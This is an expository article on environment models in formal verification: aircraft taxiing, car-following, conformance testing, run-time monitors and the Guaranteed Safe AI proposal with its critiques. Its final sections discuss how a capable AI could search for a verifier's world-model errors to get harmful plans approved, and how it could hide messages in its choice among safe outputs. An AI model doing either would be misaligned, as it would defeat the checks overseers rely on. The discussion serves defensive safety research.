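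They leave out the camera and the network, and allow every possible estimate at every step. The rest of the system becomes a small transition system, with distance and heading each divided into three ranges. The algorithm then works backwards:

1. It marks every state in which the aircraft breaks a safety rule as an error.
2. It also marks states that lead to an error whatever the network estimates next.
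3. It collects the sequences of estimates that can end in an error and forbids them.

The remaining sequences form the assumption. If the sequences include both the true positions and the estimates, a camera and network keep the aircraft safe exactly when they satisfy the assumption. Like the perception contracts described earlier, the assumption applies to any camera in any weather, but the algorithm derives it automatically.

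It also shows which mistakes are harmless. If the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to one side and turned by more than about 12° in a particular direction, the network can safely report that the aircraft is near the centre line or that it is pointing straight ahead, but not both at once.

An aircraft's true position is unknown during operation, so the researchers also computed an assumption about only the estimates. This assumption has seven states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 distance ranges instead of three, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

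An assumption about estimates alone is stricter, because the same sequence of estimates can occur on several true paths, and the assumption must rule it out if any of those paths is unsafe. In some systems, this would rule out every sequence. Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates from 11,108 images to calculate how likely TaxiNet is to break the assumption. The probability approaches 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. A run-time check that stops the aircraft whenever the network breaks the assumption would keep it safe, but it would eventually stop almost every aircraft, possibly when there was no danger.

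The method gives the researchers a precise requirement to use in training and testing. It does not prove that the network satisfies the assumption, which they consider infeasible.

### Introspective environment modelling

Seshia proposes this kind of backward reasoning as a general answer to the problem of unknown variables, and calls it introspective environment modelling. An algorithm examines the system and finds an assumption under which the property holds, rather than listing everything that might be on the road. The assumption may refer only to the system's own state, its sensor readings and its outputs. It must also take little computation to check during operation, and it must fail early enough for the system to react before the property fails.

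Seshia's example is a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s beside a line of five slower cars, any of which may change lane. A perfect laser sensor covers the whole scene, and the car needs 40 m to stop. Seshia concludes that the car can avoid a collision during the next sensor interval if the nearest of the five moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the second at less than 0.5 m/s. The other three may do anything because they are beyond the braking distance, and the system does not need to predict why any driver might change lane.

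The derivation allows the car 2 seconds to stop, but stopping from 20 m/s within 40 m takes 4 seconds at constant braking. The other cars therefore have twice as long to drift across, so the safe limits are lower than the example states. Seshia calls this reasoning tedious even for such a small case and argues that algorithms should do it.

One algorithm treats the system and its environment as opponents in a game. It works out every way the environment can force a failure and represents these as a graph. It then removes a set of moves to cut every path to failure at least a chosen number of steps before the failure. In the demonstration, three cars drive on a road of ten squares, and car A must keep car B in sight while car C may get between them. The resulting assumption forbids three moves, including B advancing from square 6 to 8 while C jumps from 1 to 5, when A is in square 4.

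This method works only if the road can be divided sensibly into squares, and Seshia says it is hard to scale to larger problems. It also moves part of the problem into the sensor model. An assumption about the sensor readings does not cover objects that can affect the car without showing up in those readings. Seshia expects sensors to be easier to model than environments because there are fewer types of sensor.

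### Learning assumptions from simulations

Many industrial models are too large or complicated for exact backward reasoning, but engineers can still run them. In *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020) treat the search for an assumption as a classification problem. Their program simulates random inputs and labels each one good if the output meets the requirement and bad if it doesn't. It tries temporal formulas, shortest first, until it finds one that separates the two groups well. It then searches for an input that satisfies the formula but whose output breaks the requirement. If it finds one, it adds that input to the bad group and continues.

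In the two-car example, suppose the simulated cars don't collide when the lead car brakes at 4, 6, 8 or 9 m/s², but do when it brakes at 11 or 12 m/s². Any limit between 9 and 11 separates these runs. If collisions start just above 10, a limit of 9.5 is safe but slightly too strict, while 10.5 allows collisions. The search would have to try a value between 10 and 10.5 to show that the 10.5 limit is wrong. The program accepts an assumption when a search with a fixed number of simulations finds no counterexample, so acceptance does not prove that the assumption is safe.

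Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021) present a tool called EPIcuRus in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*. It learns a candidate assumption from simulations, and a model checker then tries to prove that the requirement always holds under that assumption. If the proof succeeds, they call the assumption sound. They also want it to be informative, meaning as weak as possible.

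These aims conflict. For the two cars, the exact condition on the gap *g* and the lead car's braking *a* is *g* ≥ 60 − 200/*a*. The simpler condition "*a* is at most 8 and *g* is at least 35" is also sound, but it excludes safe cases, such as a gap of 45 m with braking at 10 m/s². More complicated conditions can exclude fewer safe cases, but they are harder, and perhaps impossible, for the model checker to prove.

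Gaaloul and colleagues encountered this problem with a component that controls the orientation of a satellite. One requirement is to command almost no turning force when the satellite already points the right way. The component fails this requirement when tested alone, because the test includes inputs that the rest of the satellite would never send. The engineers' own assumption requires a sum of ten terms, which combine rotation speeds with the momentum of the reaction wheels, to stay between −1 and 1. When the researchers prioritised informativeness, EPIcuRus learned something close to this, but without a proof. When they prioritised provable assumptions, it took about six hours to find a simpler one that the engineers still considered useful.

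They also compared learning methods on 32 combinations of requirement and input type, taken from the satellite and from aerospace models published by Lockheed Martin. Genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines formulas and keeps the best, found sound assumptions for 31. Decision trees succeeded for 26 and random search for 22.

### Empty proofs

An assumption can be so strong that the proof holds however the system behaves. If the verifier assumes that the lead car always stays at least 1 m ahead of the follower, it follows immediately that the cars never collide, even if the follower has no brakes.

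*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) proposes a test that excludes such cases. A condition counts as an environment assumption only if the environment has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the system does. A lead car cannot guarantee that it stays 1 m ahead of a faster follower, so this condition fails the test, but a limit on the lead car's own braking passes. The test also excludes assumptions that no environment can satisfy, which have the same effect as a contradictory operational design domain.

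Their test can be slow, because its worst-case running time for formulas in linear temporal logic grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. A quicker check is to have the verifier try to prove something that should be false, such as "the lead car never brakes", under the same assumptions. If it succeeds, the assumptions have removed the behaviour the model was meant to test. This check can miss other problems. For example, it would not catch the assumption that the lead car stays 1 m ahead, because the car can still brake under that assumption.

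### Rare behaviour and combined causes

The model must keep any behaviour that can cause a violation, however rarely it occurs. Models learned from data can easily miss the rare ones. In *Counter-Example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, Chen et al. (2019) learn a bound on the environment's behaviour that holds with high probability. If verification fails within this bound, they use the counterexamples to refine it. They tested the method on a simple multi-robot system and on lane changes, using recordings of human drivers.

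Such a limit makes verification practical, but it leaves out the rarest behaviour, which may also be the most dangerous. If a car encounters 20 braking manoeuvres a day and the limit covers 99.9% of them, the car will meet one outside the limit about every 50 days. The modeller can add this risk to the calculation if the requirement sets a maximum probability of collision, but has to keep the rare manoeuvres in the model if the requirement is that no collision ever happens.

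An engineer who tests details one at a time can also remove too much from the model. Suppose the gap is 40 m, the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², and the engineer wants to know whether small variations in the follower's reaction time and brakes matter.

| Reaction time | Follower's braking | Safe gap | Result at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 5.0 m/s² | 35.0 m | Safe |
| 1.2 s | 5.0 m/s² | 39.0 m | Safe |
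| 1.0 s | 4.6 m/s² | 38.5 m | Safe |
| 1.2 s | 4.6 m/s² | 42.5 m | Collision |

Neither variation causes a collision by itself, so an engineer who tests them separately might fix both at their normal values. The model would then omit a real violation.

### When the property or the controller changes

A third car behind the follower has no effect on whether the follower hits the lead car, as long as the follower brakes the same way with or without it, so the modeller can leave it out. If the property is instead that no cars in the lane collide, the model must include the third car, because it might hit the follower.

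The third car can also become relevant without a change in the property. Suppose engineers change the controller so that it brakes more gently when another car is close behind. The third car now affects the follower's braking and therefore the gap in front. Verification using the old model would prove the new controller safe without representing the situation in which it brakes too gently.

Numerical assumptions change as well. With a gap of 40 m and a reaction time of 1 second, the lead car may brake at up to 10 m/s². If new software cuts the reaction time to half a second, the limit rises to 20 m/s². If an update increases the reaction time to 1.5 seconds, the limit falls to 6.7 m/s², and the earlier proof for a lead car that brakes at 8 m/s² no longer holds.

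Engineers would like to reuse earlier work after such changes, but a model coarse enough to cover many questions may be too coarse to answer any of them. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) examines this problem for a single network. Some verifiers save time by storing an enclosure of a layer's values, called a template, for which they have already proved the property. If the layer's values for a new question fall inside the template, the old proof covers that question too. But every neuron that is undecided in a covered question is also undecided in the template. A template that covers many questions therefore has many undecided neurons, and its bounds are likely to be too loose to prove the property.

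## Checking the model against the world

The methods in the previous section work from equations and simulations that people wrote, so the resulting model can still omit real behaviour. Measurements of the real system can expose these omissions. Engineers can compare the model with recorded runs before the system enters service, and software can continue the comparison while the system operates.

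### Three kinds of conformance

A model conforms to a real system if it accounts for all of the system's observed behaviour. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) distinguishes three versions of this relation, each stronger than the last.

| Relation | What the model must reproduce | Properties that carry over to the real system |
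|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Each measured output, at the time of its measurement | Safety properties of the outputs |
| Trace conformance | Each whole sequence of outputs, in a single run | Also properties that link outputs at different times |
| Simulation conformance | Each whole sequence of outputs and internal states, in a single run | Also properties of the internal states |

The last is a simulation relation that pairs each real state with the same state in the model. Checking it requires measurements of the full state. The recall score for the runway image generator was a similar check for pictures.

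When a model fails the test, engineers can enlarge its disturbances until it covers every recorded run. Very large disturbances would always work, but they would also produce many spurious counterexamples. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) therefore looks for the model with the smallest reachable sets that still contain every measurement. Lützow and colleagues solve this problem for all three relations with linear programming, a fast method for minimising a quantity under linear constraints.

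### One variable, three runs

In the lane example, the controller halves the vehicle's offset *x* from the centre every half second. A real vehicle also meets wind and uneven road, so the model needs a disturbance *w* of unknown size:

$$x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le \alpha$$

The test has to find the smallest *α* that covers the recordings. In each period, the error from earlier periods halves and the disturbance adds up to *α*. From an offset of 1 m, the model can therefore reach 0.5 ± *α* after one period, 0.25 ± 1.5*α* after two and 0.125 ± 1.75*α* after three. Suppose engineers record three runs:

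| Run | Measured offsets (m) | *α* for reachset conformance | *α* for trace conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.56, 0.34, 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.00, 0.45, 0.19, 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.00, 0.60, 0.16, 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With *α* = 0, the model predicts 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 m, so it covers none of the runs. Reachset conformance needs *α* = 0.10, because the first measurement in run 3 is 0.10 m above the prediction and the later ones need a smaller *α*. Trace conformance also compares each measurement with the one before. From 0.60 m, the undisturbed model predicts a move to 0.30 m, but the vehicle moved to 0.16 m, so *α* must be 0.14.

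The choice matters if the property links two measurements. With *α* = 0.10, the offset in the model falls by at most 0.40 m during the second period. In run 3, the real vehicle's offset fell by 0.44 m, so a verifier would prove a limit that the vehicle has already exceeded.

The disturbance also weakens the earlier result that this vehicle comes within 1 mm of the centre after ten periods. With *α* = 0.14, the model guarantees only that it comes within about 28 cm.

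The disturbances that the program finds can show what the model lacks. In *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), one disturbance interval ran from −0.036 to −0.003, entirely below zero, whereas random gusts would push in both directions. This one-sided bias came from the ground effect, an aerodynamic force close to the ground.

Other errors are harder to recognise. In one of Lützow and colleagues' simulations, a quadrotor was 5% heavier than its model, and the program covered the difference with disturbances. The rotor commands stayed within about 10% of the value needed to hover. The error in acceleration is proportional to thrust, so it would roughly double in a manoeuvre that needs twice the thrust, and disturbances fitted to gentle flight might not cover the larger error.

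### What a finite number of runs can establish

A model does not conform if even one run falls outside its reachable sets. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that no finite number of runs can prove conformance. Statistics can, however, bound the chance that the next run falls outside the sets.

In the lane example, a fourth run from the same random process has at most a 1 in 4 chance of needing a larger *α* than the first three, by the same reasoning as for the largest of the sampled network outputs. Lützow and colleagues prove a general version. If the program adjusts *d* sizes to cover *n* runs, the model covers a new run with an average probability of at least

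$$1 - \frac{d}{n+1}$$

The average is over all the data sets that engineers might have collected, and an unlucky data set can give a worse model. A second formula accounts for this by giving the confidence that a particular model reaches a given coverage. With one adjustable size, 99 runs give an average coverage of at least 99%, but 95% confidence that a particular model has that coverage takes 299 runs. For a pendulum with five adjustable sizes, 500 runs give more than 99.9999% confidence of at least 95% coverage, and 98% coverage at the same confidence level takes about 1,160 runs.

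Engineers can instead use conformal prediction. They fit the disturbances to some of the runs, then multiply all the disturbances by one factor, chosen so that the model covers enough of the remaining runs. This can guarantee the same average coverage, but the actual coverage depends more on which runs were collected because fewer runs determine the factor. Lützow and colleagues compared the two approaches on the quadrotor with 50 data sets. Their own models covered at least 90% of new runs for every data set, while the models with a conformal factor fell below 90% for up to 12 of them.

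Both guarantees assume that the recorded runs and the new one are independent samples from the same conditions. Half-second pieces cut from one drive are not independent runs, and summer recordings give no guarantee for winter. The guarantees also apply only to measured values, so if a sensor has a constant error, a model can fit its readings and still be wrong about the true states.

Even when the assumptions hold, 95% coverage means that a proof about the model may not apply to one run in 20. Engineers would need about three million runs to show with 95% confidence that a model with one adjustable size fails to cover at most one run in a million.

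### Tests on a robot arm and model ships

Lützow and colleagues also applied their method to recordings of a KUKA industrial robot. They set seven disturbance sizes using 200 half-second excerpts, which guarantees average coverage of about 97%. The model with reachset conformance covered about 98% of new excerpts, but these came from the same collection of recorded movements, so the result does not show how well the model would cover a different kind of movement.

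In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) tested a model on later runs with real hardware. They steered a model ship across a laboratory pool with random commands in about 100 trials. They used the measured motion to calculate the force their equations did not account for, and took its lowest and highest values as the limits of the disturbance. In 60 later trials with waves, the disturbance went outside these limits twice.

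Two misses in 60 trials could occur even if conditions had not changed. The comparison uses four limits on forward and sideways force. By the formula above, four limits from 100 trials could miss about 4% of new trials, or 2.4 out of 60.

Dietrich and colleagues then drew disturbances from within the limits, simulated thousands of paths and computed reachable sets that contain at least about 96% of such paths at each moment. That percentage applies to the simulation and does not account for disturbances outside the limits, although a ship that meets one may still stay inside the reachable set.

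### Turning an assumption into a monitor

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a condition while the system operates. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, start from a proof of the form "if assumption *A* holds, the system guarantees *G*". Adding a monitor gives

$$(A \Rightarrow G) \wedge (\neg A \Rightarrow \text{Alarm})$$

As long as the monitor works, either the guarantee holds or there is an alarm.

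The monitor can check only the information that reaches it. Sokolsky and colleagues illustrate this with a program that calculates the length of a journey from lines of GPS data, each with a time, a latitude and a longitude. One version reads the numbers one by one. If a new sensor adds the altitude to each line, this version reads the altitude as the time of the next point, and the monitor soon raises an alarm because the values make no sense. A second version reads whole lines. If the line breaks disappear, it reads the first point and ignores the rest. The values it has read are all valid, so the monitor raises no alarm and the program returns a wrong distance.

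Before using the monitor, Sokolsky and colleagues check that it accepts every input the assumption allows. This rules out false alarms on valid data but does not show that the monitor rejects every harmful input.

### Deriving the monitor by proof

A monitor that checks the safety property itself raises an alarm only after the property has failed. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive an earlier check from a verified model. ModelPlex is the part of the theorem prover KeYmaera X that supplied the formulas for the highway-driving networks.

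One example is a water tank with a maximum level *m*. A controller sets the flow *f*, which is negative when water leaves, and at most *ε* seconds pass before the controller can change the flow again. The model allows any flow between −1 and (*m* − *x*)/*ε*, where *x* is the current level. A proof shows that the tank never overflows under this rule.

The derivation begins with the statement that some run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. KeYmaera X replaces each part of the model with arithmetic that implies it. With $x^+$ for the new level and *t* for the time since the last decision, the result is

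$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f\,t, \qquad x \ge 0,\; x^+ \ge 0,\; 0 \le t \le \varepsilon$$

If the measurements satisfy these conditions, the model has a matching run, so the safety proof applies to what has just happened. Mitsch and Platzer point out that a person could easily get the conditions wrong. For example, the model sets its clock to zero after each decision, and someone might copy this into the monitor as *t* = 0, even though the clock has advanced by the next measurement.

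ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9.5, and the controller acts at least once a second.

- The controller monitor checks a decision before it takes effect. The highest safe inflow is 0.5 litres per second, so a request for 0.8 fails.
- The model monitor compares the last two measurements. If the inflow was 0.2 litres per second but the level rose by 0.4 litres in a second, something outside the model is filling the tank.
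- The prediction monitor allows for limited errors in the model. If unmodelled effects can add 0.1 litres per second, the highest safe inflow is 0.4.

A monitor that checks the property would accept the request for 0.8 litres per second, because 9.5 litres is still a safe level, and the tank would then overflow before the next decision.

The prediction monitor works only if the model's error has a limit. If the real tank could fill at any speed between two measurements, no monitor could guarantee safety. The equation for $x^+$ also needs some tolerance, because real measurements never match it exactly.

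### Handing over to a verified controller

An alarm helps only if the system has a safe response. In the Simplex design from the 1990s, a complicated, unverified controller normally runs the system. When its decisions become unsafe, a simpler, verified controller takes over. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors work similarly but also check whether the physical surroundings behave as modeled.

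Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built such a system for a small wheeled robot. The robot measures its distance *d* from an obstacle and may keep driving only if

$$d \ge \varepsilon V$$

Here *V* is its top speed of 25 cm/s and *ε* is the longest time between decisions, 0.22 seconds, so the limit is 5.5 cm. The fallback is to stop. In one test, a deliberately faulty controller accelerated to top speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over at about 4.6 cm, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from the obstacle.

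The safety guarantee depends on which monitor detects a problem. If the controller chooses an unsafe action while the surroundings match the model, the proof shows that the fallback keeps the robot safe. If the surroundings violate the model, for instance because the obstacle rushes towards the robot, the proof no longer applies, and the robot can only try to avoid a collision.

Bohrer and colleagues also proved that the monitor's compiled code, including its rounding, implements the verified conditions. The code stores each number as a range. If the ranges are too wide to decide a comparison, the monitor treats the check as failed.

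This chain of proofs still assumes correct sensor readings. The robot's laser sensor detected obstacles about 94% of the time, with distance errors of up to 3 cm. A safety margin of about 3 cm allows for the distance errors but does not help when the sensor misses an obstacle.

### Assumptions that the system cannot sense

Some assumptions concern things that no sensor on the system measures. In the two-car example, the follower assumes a limit on how hard the lead car can brake. It can measure only how hard the lead car is braking now, so it detects a violation only after the dangerous braking has begun.

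When a monitor can't observe a quantity directly, it can sometimes use a related one. For example, the taxiing assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived uses the network's estimates. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state. A second sensor that shares no faults with the first can also help, because if a camera misses a cyclist, a monitor that relies on the same camera will miss the cyclist too.

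### Alarms that come too late

At 20 m/s, a follower 40 m behind a lead car hits it if the lead car brakes at 12 m/s², which exceeds the assumed limit. A monitor might detect the violation within half a second, but the alarm does not make the follower stop any sooner, because the follower already responds to any braking after 1 second and then brakes as hard as its model allows.

An assumption about the follower's own brakes is easier to protect. If routine stops show that the car now brakes at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, the software can increase the gap from 35 m to 45 m before an emergency. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that, for each monitored condition, engineers specify the signal, how often the monitor reads it, the threshold, the deadline for responding, and who may resolve the alarm.

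Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of looking ahead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tested monitors on driving missions with deliberate faults, such as a delay that left too little time to reach the goal. A monitor that checked only the current state detected 41% of the faults and triggered about 30 fallbacks on average, but the missions succeeded 44% of the time, the same as without a monitor. A monitor that predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised the success rate.

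Dietrich and colleagues compared three ways for a model tugboat to decide when to turn away from another ship. The first uses the ships' current positions and motion, the second uses one predicted path for the other ship, and the third uses the other ship's whole reachable set. The table shows the results with waves.

| Basis of the decision | Head-on: detected | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: average time until the turn | Crossing: detected | Crossing: collisions | Crossing: average time until the turn |
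|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current motion | 90% | 10% | 2.95 s | 100% | 0% | 4.89 s |
| One predicted path | 75% | 38% | 8.64 s | 100% | 8% | 5.50 s |
| Reachable set | 100% | 0% | 5.54 s | 100% | 0% | 5.61 s |

The reachable set gave a much earlier warning than the single path in head-on encounters, but not in crossings. Each percentage comes from only 8 to 12 encounters. The reachable set was tested in 20 encounters in total, and even zero collisions in that many is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%.

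Computing time is a smaller obstacle. The ship's monitor took 0.15 to 0.6 seconds per check, which is fast enough for slow vessels. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checked 60 specifications on a real self-driving vehicle for two hours without missing a deadline. The monitor ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that cost $55.

### The cost of false alarms

Noisy readings force a compromise between a fast alarm and a reliable one. Suppose each reading of the lead car's speed may be wrong by 0.2 m/s. Two readings 0.1 seconds apart give its braking with an error of up to 4 m/s², so a car that brakes at 5 m/s² may appear to brake at 9. With readings half a second apart, the error falls to 0.8 m/s², but the alarm comes later. Even then, to catch every car that brakes harder than 10 m/s², the monitor must react to any measured value above 9.2, which a car braking at only 8.5 may produce.

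A monitor that checks often will raise many false alarms even if its error rate is tiny. One that runs ten times a second and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 checks will raise one about every 2.8 hours. If real violations occur once in 1,000 hours, there are about 360 false alarms for each real one. False alarms can endanger the cars behind if every alarm triggers hard braking, and a person who receives the alarms may stop responding to them. The ship experiments do not measure this problem, because every trial placed the two ships on course for an encounter.

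Bohrer and colleagues reduced false alarms by monitoring only the conditions their proof depends on. The robot's equations give one exact distance for each moment, which a real sensor will never match. The proof requires only that enough distance remain for the robot to reach its next decision safely, so the monitor allows harmless deviations. In their tests, the monitor did not raise excessive false alarms, which they count as evidence that the model fits the robot.

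Frequent alarms from such a monitor suggest that the model itself is wrong, in which case Mitsch and Platzer advise revising it. Engineers can add the new recordings to the conformance test. If a later run of the vehicle in its lane needs *α* = 0.17 instead of 0.14, the guaranteed distance from the centre grows from 28 to 34 cm, and the engineers must recheck whether the lane is wide enough.

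## World models for general-purpose AI

Each model described so far covers one machine with one job. A general-purpose AI system may write software, answer a patient's questions and plan a factory's deliveries on the same day, so its environment has no obvious boundary. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot show that such systems are safe enough for critical uses, and propose extending formal verification to them. Their co-authors include Seshia, who proposed introspective environment modelling.

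### Checking what the AI proposes

The proposal has three parts. The world model is an environment model that describes how the AI's outputs change the world. The safety specification is the property to be verified. The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI, or one of its outputs, satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

Suppose a language model proposes a day's pumping schedule for a reservoir. The world model gives the range of possible water levels after each hour, and the specification sets the highest safe level. The pumps receive the schedule only if the verifier proves that the water never rises above that level. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model produced the schedule, so nobody has to verify the language model's billions of weights. Verifying them would be hard, because the enclosures of language models described earlier cover only tiny changes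 to the input.

A specification about the consequences of an output, such as "the reservoir never overflows", needs a world model, while one about only the output itself, such as "never run two pumps at once", does not. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to over-approximate these effects where feasible.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" uses the word "guarantee" broadly. It can mean a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate as computing time grows. The paper rates verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, where only the top three levels count as strong. At level 8, the verifier tests the system and can calculate how much of its possible behaviour remains unchecked. Level 9 gives a sound limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short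 enough for people to read.

Specifications become harder to write as the AI's tasks become more general. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person receiving it. A rule against advice that the AI "believes" is harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also list narrower goals, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

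### Six levels of world model

They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested by whether they give enough weight to models that people have written |
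| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None: the specification must hold in every possible world |

The network that generated runway images for the taxiing studies would be at level 1. A sound abstraction, at level 4, is a simulation relation between physics and the model, so the model can reproduce everything that is physically possible. Level 5 suits pure computation, such as a sorting method, because a proof that it always puts a list in order does not depend on physical conditions.

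One system can combine models with different levels of rigor, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of its users. Engineers can write a model by hand when they know or control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that modeling the economy or an ecosystem will require machine learning. A language model could write probabilistic programs, similar to the Scenic programs that describe traffic, for experts to read and correct. Another method, Bayesian inference, keeps many candidate theories and weights each by how well it explains the data. Exact Bayesian inference usually takes too much computation, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training networks to approximate it.

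Deriving models from physics would also take immense computation, and physical laws alone would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on the state of human cells, which must be measured.

### Uncertainty about the model itself

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where the modeller can give each possibility a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller can list the possibilities but cannot say how likely each one is.

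Suppose a plan has a 0.1% chance of causing harm according to one model and 5% according to another, and the specification allows at most 1%. If the modeller is 99% confident in the first model, the average risk is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.15%, and the plan passes. If the modeller has no basis for such weights, the verifier has to use the worst case of 5%, and the plan fails. Neither calculation is reliable if both models are wrong.

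For human behaviour, they recommend a nondeterministic model, like that of the lead car, because an accurate model of a person might be impossible to interpret. They also give a formula for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With *ε* = 0.001, a proof for 1,000 steps gives only 37% confidence. To reach 99%, *ε* would have to be about 0.00001. The formula also requires the limit on *ε* to hold at every step, whatever happened in earlier steps.

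A capable AI could make that limit hard to defend. If the model wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million, a system that tries a million harmful plans at random has a 63% chance of finding one that passes. A system that deliberately searches for the model's mistakes would need fewer attempts. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem with specifications, in which a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it.

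### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so limited knowledge leads to a weaker guarantee.
- An AI that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict their effects, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.
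- Every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model states them openly.

The argument from dangerous plans is the weakest, because an attacker has to predict only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route. An AI's ability to predict the world also does not give people a model they can inspect.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

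In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson makes a similar point about the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software had no internal design faults, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so about 80% of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

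Biology is even harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, which has two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and we also lack the data needed to start simulating one. According to Dickson, a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't need a complete record of the starting conditions. Similarly, the car-following proof assumed a limit on the lead car's braking but nothing about its driver.

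This answers the demand for complete data when someone can justify a useful limit. But for an unfamiliar virus, the only defensible range might run from harmless to fatal, and the verifier would then reject every new sequence. In a comment on Ammann's replies, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that such useful over-approximations are feasible.

Ammann's example of a simplified model comes from a table-tennis robot built by Google DeepMind. Its designers used three extra springs to represent the bat's soft rubber in a simulator, and the robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people. This shows that a simple model can be good enough for a task, but Ammann acknowledges that the spring model has no proven error bound.

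Critics and advocates sometimes discuss different claims. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that Dalrymple and colleagues propose something narrower, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Their paper contains both this idea and a broader example that limits the risk of any sequence. Dickson's objection applies to the broader example. The narrower idea needs no model of the body because it only compares sequences with a fixed list, but it misses new pathogens.

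Martínez Suñé, who works on a research programme based on the proposal, also objects to Dickson's claim that its advocates promise a failure rate of zero. The specification may allow a stated probability of harm. This is a more modest promise, but the probability is no more accurate than the model used to calculate it.

### Channels outside the model

Even an approved output may have effects that the model leaves out. For example, an AI could encode a message to a person or another program in its choice among safe pumping schedules. With 1,024 acceptable schedules, each choice can carry 10 bits, so a year of daily schedules could carry 3,650 bits, or about 450 characters of text.

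Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is both correct and unique. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit each time. Where uniqueness is too strict, the verifier could limit how much information the choice among correct solutions can carry. The limit covers only the content of the answer, so engineers would also have to stop the AI from signalling through its timing.

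Few tasks have a single right answer, and conversation certainly does not. One commenter asks how to over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann's answer is to restrict the use of such systems. The proposal is meant for AI that may be too dangerous for people to deal with directly, and Ammann does not present it as a solution to every AI risk. The commenter also asks how much economically valuable work would remain under such restrictions, which depends on how many tasks people can specify narrowly.

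For physical systems, Ammann also proposes a version of the Simplex design, in which the verifier only has to confirm that, a couple of steps ahead, the backup controller could still bring the system to safety. Together with run-time monitors, this suits a reservoir, where the backup can close a valve, but not a system that sends messages to people, because a backup cannot make someone forget a persuasive message.

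### What ARIA's programme has done

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is developing these ideas in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple set up and Ammann now directs. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to use frontier AI in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

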